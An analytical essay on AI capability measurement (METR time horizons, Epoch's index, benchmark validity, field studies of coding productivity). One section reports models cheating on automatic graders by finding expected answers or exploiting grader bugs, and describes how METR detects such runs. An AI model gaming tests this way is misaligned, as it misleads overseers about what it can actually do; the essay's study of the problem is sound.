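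METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, mostly with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes four hours and another takes nine, the task counts as six hours long, the square root of 4 × 9. Each task typically has about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

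Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = c − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The values c and β are estimated separately for each model. This is the item response curve with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives 80%.

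Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β is 0.69, so its odds of success double each time the task length halves. The odds are then 2 to 1 on an eight-hour task and 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a four-hour task. The model's 80% horizon is therefore four hours.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. The even chance of success at that length is an average, and a model's success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

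If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance on each attempt, all six attempts would have succeeded on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model. Marcus considers it a flawed measure of difficulty partly for this reason. METR replies that human time still predicts success well across the whole range of tasks. Both can be true, since a measure can work well for comparing ten-minute tasks with ten-hour ones and poorly for comparing two tasks of the same length.

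Witkin disputes the timings themselves in *Against the METR graph*, objecting that METR relies on a very small and biased group of people. METR says that most of these contractors attended leading universities and that they have about five years of relevant experience on average. It thinks its timings probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the contractors lack the background knowledge of someone already working on the project.

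Counting only successful attempts has the opposite effect. People who failed would presumably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter. The median-player figure for ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem.

If every task length were too high by the same factor, each model's horizon would be too high by that factor, but the doubling time of horizons would not change. The trend is wrong only if the error differs between short and long tasks. It could well differ, because failures are probably more common on long tasks, as are task lengths that were estimated instead of timed.

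### When models outgrew the tasks

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Most of the tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR (2026) acknowledged that it needed longer ones. In January 2026, METR's Time Horizon 1.1 expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

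Changing the tasks can change the result for the same model. According to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of four hours and 50 minutes in the old suite and five hours and 20 minutes in the new one. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates for later models.

By April, METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show where its ability ended. Opus 4.6 was close to the situation of the model that solves all four items.

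METR had already lowered this estimate in March, when it corrected a mistake in its regularisation. The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A change in regularisation should have little effect when a suite has enough hard tasks.

In May, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours" and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its task suite. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, so any estimate above 16 hours depends on those few tasks and on the assumption that the curve keeps the same shape.

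Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite had become too easy only because METR looks at 50% success, and that a standard of 80% would leave plenty of room to measure further progress. He is right that there would be room, since Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at about four hours. But four hours is only two doublings below 16 hours. If horizons double every four months, the higher standard would keep the suite useful for about eight more months.

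He also argues that a 50% success rate reveals little about reliability, and the curve supports this. In the example with a 16-hour horizon, a 99% success rate requires a task 1/99 as long, or about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. It publishes an 80% horizon, which it reports has grown at a similar rate to the 50% one.

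### Runs in which the model cheated

A model can pass an automatic grader without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answers or exploiting a bug in the grader. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of this in the runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them.

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The lowest estimate must come from counting those runs as failures, and the highest from counting them as successes. The highest is at least about 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

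The lowest figure is arguably the best measure of the model's performance, since the model did not complete the tasks on which it cheated. It may understate the model's ability, though, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving out the runs with cheating could overstate the model's ability, because models may cheat more often on tasks that are hard for them.

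The highest figure counts runs that used shortcuts instead of doing the task as successes. It is also far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so it would be a meaningless measurement even if no run had used a shortcut. A better test would remove the shortcuts and rerun the affected tasks.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

In November 2026 METR published an update based on a new set of tasks and warned that models are getting harder to measure even as they improve quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

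Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of human performance at grading philosophical arguments.

Extending the scale this way makes its original meaning harder to keep. Timing four people on a 160-hour task takes 640 hours of skilled work, and doing this for 20 such tasks would take more than six years of one person's working time. METR can use estimates instead of timings, which takes much less work, but an estimate for a month-long project may easily be wrong by a factor of two, a full doubling on METR's scale.

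Open-ended tasks also lack an automatic grader, so people have to decide what counts as a success, and the horizon depends on how strict they are. If METR's staff had asked for a usable first draft rather than a useful evaluation, some of the designs might have passed.

### Saturated, faulty and mixed results

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of ability than any single benchmark in it, but it can measure only what at least one of those benchmarks measures. A saturated benchmark contributes almost nothing to the estimate for a new model. Few models do well on very hard benchmarks at first, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes the newest benchmarks seem somewhat harder than they are.

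The estimates for the strongest models therefore depend on a small number of tests. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro extends 4.4 points above the estimate but only 2.4 below it. One would expect this asymmetry when many benchmarks can set a lower limit on a model's ability but few can set an upper limit. Epoch AI can keep the index useful by adding harder benchmarks, as long as enough models are tested on both the old and the new ones.

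Faulty items cause a subtler error, because the formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model would score 100%. Suppose that 16% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, as OpenAI's audit suggests for SWE-bench Verified. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks then scores 75.6%, and one that solves 97% scores 81.5%. The formula converts these scores into capabilities that are only about a quarter as far apart as they would be if the models were scored on the sound tasks alone.

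Faulty benchmarks can make strong models look more alike than they are. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors impose a ceiling, and suggest that users give more weight to the benchmarks they trust. This is sensible, but it means that two careful users could arrive at different rankings. Faulty tasks could also distort METR's horizon. METR has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so one broken task would be a fifth of the evidence at that length.

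Scaffolds also affect both scales. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but it takes other scores from outside sources that often use different scaffolds for different models. The index cannot separate the effect of a better scaffold from that of a better model. One favorable scaffold will not add much to the score of a model with results on 20 benchmarks, but it could add a lot to the score of a new model with results on only four, and people most want to compare new models.

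METR chooses a scaffold for each model by testing candidates on a small set of development tasks. The candidates include simple scaffolds such as ReAct and commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex. METR then runs the model on a separate set of tasks, so it does not tune the scaffold on the tasks it reports. This procedure is suitable for estimating each model's best performance, but the scaffold can differ between models, so the growth in horizons includes improvements in scaffolds.

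Marcus believes that much of the recent progress comes from such software, including code interpreters and verification tools. METR has some evidence against a large effect on its own results. Its move to new evaluation software for Time Horizon 1.1 accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates. But this compared only METR's old and new software, not the full range of scaffolds that people use. Testing Marcus's claim would require running the newest models in scaffolds from 2024.

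### Can one number describe ability?

Both scales assume that, apart from chance, a better model is better at every task. Ho and colleagues show exceptions to this. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and several do worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. The overall index could therefore mislead someone choosing a model for programming.

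Epoch AI's separate index for software engineering avoids some of this. Claude Opus 5 was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the general index, but the two tied at 161 on the software index. The two-point gap could be noise, but the software scores gave a customer who only wanted help with code no reason to prefer Fable 5.

The main argument for using a single number is that it predicts scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explains an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham, who found that two dimensions capture most of the variation. One corresponds roughly to general capability. The other distinguishes models that are strong at code but weak at mathematics and vision, a profile Burnham calls "Claudiness".

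These results depend on which benchmarks exist. The available benchmarks probably contain too much mathematics and reasoning and too little of the other work people do. Fields with many benchmarks also get extra weight. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, Epoch AI's method would count it twice, even though the questions and answers were unchanged. Ho and colleagues recognise this and would prefer to use results for individual questions, but only averages are available for many benchmarks.

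METR makes a narrower claim for its horizon, which covers software tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. In other domains it has found similar exponential trends but very different absolute levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model can thus have a horizon of many hours in programming and minutes in another field. Many people who cite the chart omit this qualification.

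Supporters can also point to the agreement between the two scales. Ho and colleagues found that capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. They give the relationship as

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, this gives just under four minutes, compared with METR's estimate of about four. For GPT-5, it gives three hours, compared with METR's estimate of two hours and 17 minutes.

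This correlation is weaker support than it seems, because any two measures that rise steadily over time will correlate strongly, even if they measure different abilities. A stricter test would be whether models ahead of the trend on one scale are also ahead of it on the other.

People also use the formula to extend METR's scale beyond its last reliable measurement. An index of 167 corresponds to a horizon of about 42 hours. Naam cites a similar calculation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's own version of the index and got 30 to 40 hours. No one had timed people on enough tasks of that length to check whether the relationship still held.

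### Has progress sped up?

A shared scale can separate the two possible causes of a fast climb in scores, items of similar difficulty and faster progress, because α belongs to the benchmark and the growth in C to the models. If capability grows by v units a year, the time a benchmark takes to go from 10% to 90% is

T = 4.39 / (αv)

Ho and colleagues found that v averaged 0.55 for the leading models. At that value, a benchmark with a slope of 4 takes two years, and one with a slope of 8 takes one year.

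Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in v. Their best fit was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. At those rates, the climb on a benchmark with a slope of 4 would have shortened from 3.1 years to 1.6. Faster model improvement may therefore be part of the reason recent benchmarks saturate quickly.

The evidence for this is suggestive. The method detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none. Epoch AI notes that growth in METR's horizons also sped up by 40% in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely, although the two scales cover many of the same models. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the results.

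Lewis raises a more fundamental objection in *General capability* (2026). Saying that progress has doubled in speed requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. He argues that no scale of AI capability has this property. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

METR's own data contain an example. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for models and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model therefore needs only a small gain in ability to go from three minutes to 30, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

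In this case, correcting the scale strengthens the evidence for an acceleration. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from four minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1, doubling about every six months over a mostly easy part of the scale. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about every three and a half months over a harder part. Even if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was five hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was still under five months.

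The choice of scale affects safety policy because one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR investigated the company's research for 11 weeks and measured the pace with Anthropic's version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

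That interval covers uncertainty in the data but not the possibility that an index point means something different at 160 than at 140. Besides using the index, METR interviewed employees and examined whether extra computing power could explain the change. Ho and colleagues likewise recommend treating a jump in the index as a reason to investigate further, not as a finding by itself.

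## Benchmark scores compared with results in real work

A company choosing a model wants to know how much useful work the model will get done, which neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's time horizon measures directly. Predictive validity is how well test scores predict results outside the test. An employer can check a hiring exam's predictive validity by comparing applicants' scores with their later job performance. To check a benchmark in the same way, a researcher needs several models with different scores to do the same real work.

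Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation r, where 0 means that scores don't predict the outcome and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. A saturated benchmark can't have a high correlation among the leading models, because their scores hardly differ. If u is the spread of the leaders' scores as a fraction of the spread among all models, then under the usual assumptions (a straight-line relationship with even scatter) the correlation among the leaders is

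r_top = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.2, this gives 0.26, so a benchmark that predicts usefulness well across all models would predict poorly which of the top five is most useful.

A high score on an agentic benchmark shows only that one system produced work that one grader accepted. If people would accept only half of the work the grader accepted from each model, the benchmark would rank the models correctly but overstate each one's success rate by a factor of two.

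### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects. METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

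The maintainers accepted 68% of those human fixes, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste or standards. METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. After METR adjusted for how strictly the maintainers judged human work, the models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some rejected patches were just badly written, while others broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

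The five models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025. The table shows how many patches passed the tests, out of 95 tasks, and the 50% time horizons METR estimated from the same tasks.

| Model | Patches that passed | Time horizon, judged by tests | Time horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
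| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both standards, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.46. With five models, only a perfect correlation would be statistically significant, and METR warns that these horizons are rough. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the benchmark overstates the level of usable work, but almost no evidence about how well it ranks models.

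METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. When METR included only models that had set records, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap may not be growing.

The models had one attempt each and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected patch. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, since their own projects had already merged them.

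### Two trials of developer speed

Even a patch that a maintainer would accept saves time only if instructing the model and checking its work takes less time than writing the patch. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour, and instructing and checking take 20 minutes. If half of the model's patches are usable and the developer has to write the rest, the task takes 50 minutes on average. If only a quarter are usable, it takes 65 minutes, which is longer than working without the model.

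In early 2025, METR measured how AI affected developers' speed. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The leading models at the time solved 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

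METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% at about the same time.

Developers' results improved as benchmark scores rose. For the returning group, the change since the first trial is a little over two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But six of the original 16 developers did not return, and METR considers the new data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld tasks from the study that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

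The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's suspicion that its own estimate is too low.

### After the code is written

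*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before merging it into the project.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. That increase also reflects other changes at the company. He et al. attribute a factor of 1.46 to AI in their main estimate, which compares developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Other methods put the average effect of adopting the tools at 14% to 42%.

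Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median size grew from 35 to 61 lines. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. He and his colleagues call this essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose by about two thirds, from 9% to 15%. The share that undo earlier changes fell slightly, which is reassuring about sudden failures, but this measure can miss code that works and is hard to maintain.

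Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released during the study, solved about 77% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold. But the company records in the study don't show which model each developer used. He et al. looked for jumps in output after three model releases, then ran the same test on a made-up release date in August 2025 and found an equally large jump. The data therefore can't separate the effect of higher-scoring models on output from the effect of developers using AI more.

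Reviewing became the bottleneck, as the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written review comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but weaker pattern in open-source AI projects. People typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

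In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains from writing code to releasing software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (recorded sets of code changes) by 40%. The increase reached 140% with the addition of agents that work alongside the developer, and 180% with the further addition of agents that work alone. Yet the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

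No single benchmark score covers all three kinds of tool, because an agentic test doesn't suit a program that only completes lines. As agents became more common, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from about half the tasks to four fifths. The effects on coding activity followed the timing of major model launches, which is some evidence that better models led to more coding.

Demirer and colleagues explain the small rise in releases by treating AI output and human effort as complements. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a lack of the other. A one-step version of such a model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

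Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H the human effort in later steps and Y the finished software, all equal to 1 before AI. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The extra code may also be worth less. Agents that work alongside developers raised the number of lines written by 741%, and some of those lines may be padding. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether users have yet to find them. Their data exclude software that companies build for internal use.

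### Research questions without an answer key

Most benchmark tasks have a fixed goal and a way to check the answer. Real work often has neither, although people can ask questions when a request is unclear. OpenAI notes that the problem reports behind its coding benchmarks came from long exchanges between developers, which aren't available to a model working alone.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

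The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing failing machines. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small tests, and had responded to AI reviewers' criticism of the drafts by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

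Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold produced mostly the same failures, so the choice of model or scaffold probably doesn't fully explain them. By METR's strictest count, that model had a time horizon of about 11 hours on software tasks. That is compatible with its failure here, because the original authors had worked on their questions for months and the agent had no automatic grader to measure its progress. Opus 4.8's very low score on ARC-AGI-3 was a better indication of how agents would do here, though one such match is weak evidence.

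Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and are co-authors of the study, whose core team includes known sceptics of runaway AI progress. The team disclosed this and released the reviews. Before the runs, it surveyed 12 collaborators, who gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nearly all of them expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but the agents did better than expected on this point.

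### The case that field studies understate AI

Field studies take months, and new models come out in the meantime. The newest model in METR's review of patches was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the time METR published the review. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. These studies can refute a claim that earlier models were as useful as their high scores suggested, but they provide little evidence about current models.

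Results in real work depend on the organisation as well as the AI. In the illustrative formula, the extra code raises output by 24%. If a company had twice the human effort available for the later steps, the same code would raise its output by 88%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code collections and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A benchmark could therefore measure a model's ability correctly and still be a poor predictor of how much a particular company gains from using the model.

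Higher estimates come from inside AI organisations. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, assuming that the code is as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Demirer and colleagues' figures for lines of code give reason to doubt his assumption.

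METR's investigation of Anthropic attributed roughly 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, models with high scores are doing valuable work. But METR judged the pace largely by benchmark scores, so the result can't independently validate benchmarks. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

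Workers' own estimates are higher still. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) typically said that AI tripled their speed and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. For seven staff members, the estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used AI. Epoch AI notes that such comparisons overstate the gain, because people would never have done some of that work without AI. The developers in METR's first trial also believed that AI had sped them up, although it had slowed them down.

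None of the field studies randomly assigned models with different benchmark scores to the same kind of work. METR's trials compared AI with no AI, and the two large observational studies compared developers before and after they adopted the tools. A company could do this by randomly assigning each incoming task to one of several models, hiding the model's name from reviewers, and recording how much human time each task takes before the work is acceptable. With enough models, it could calculate how well each benchmark predicts the time saved.
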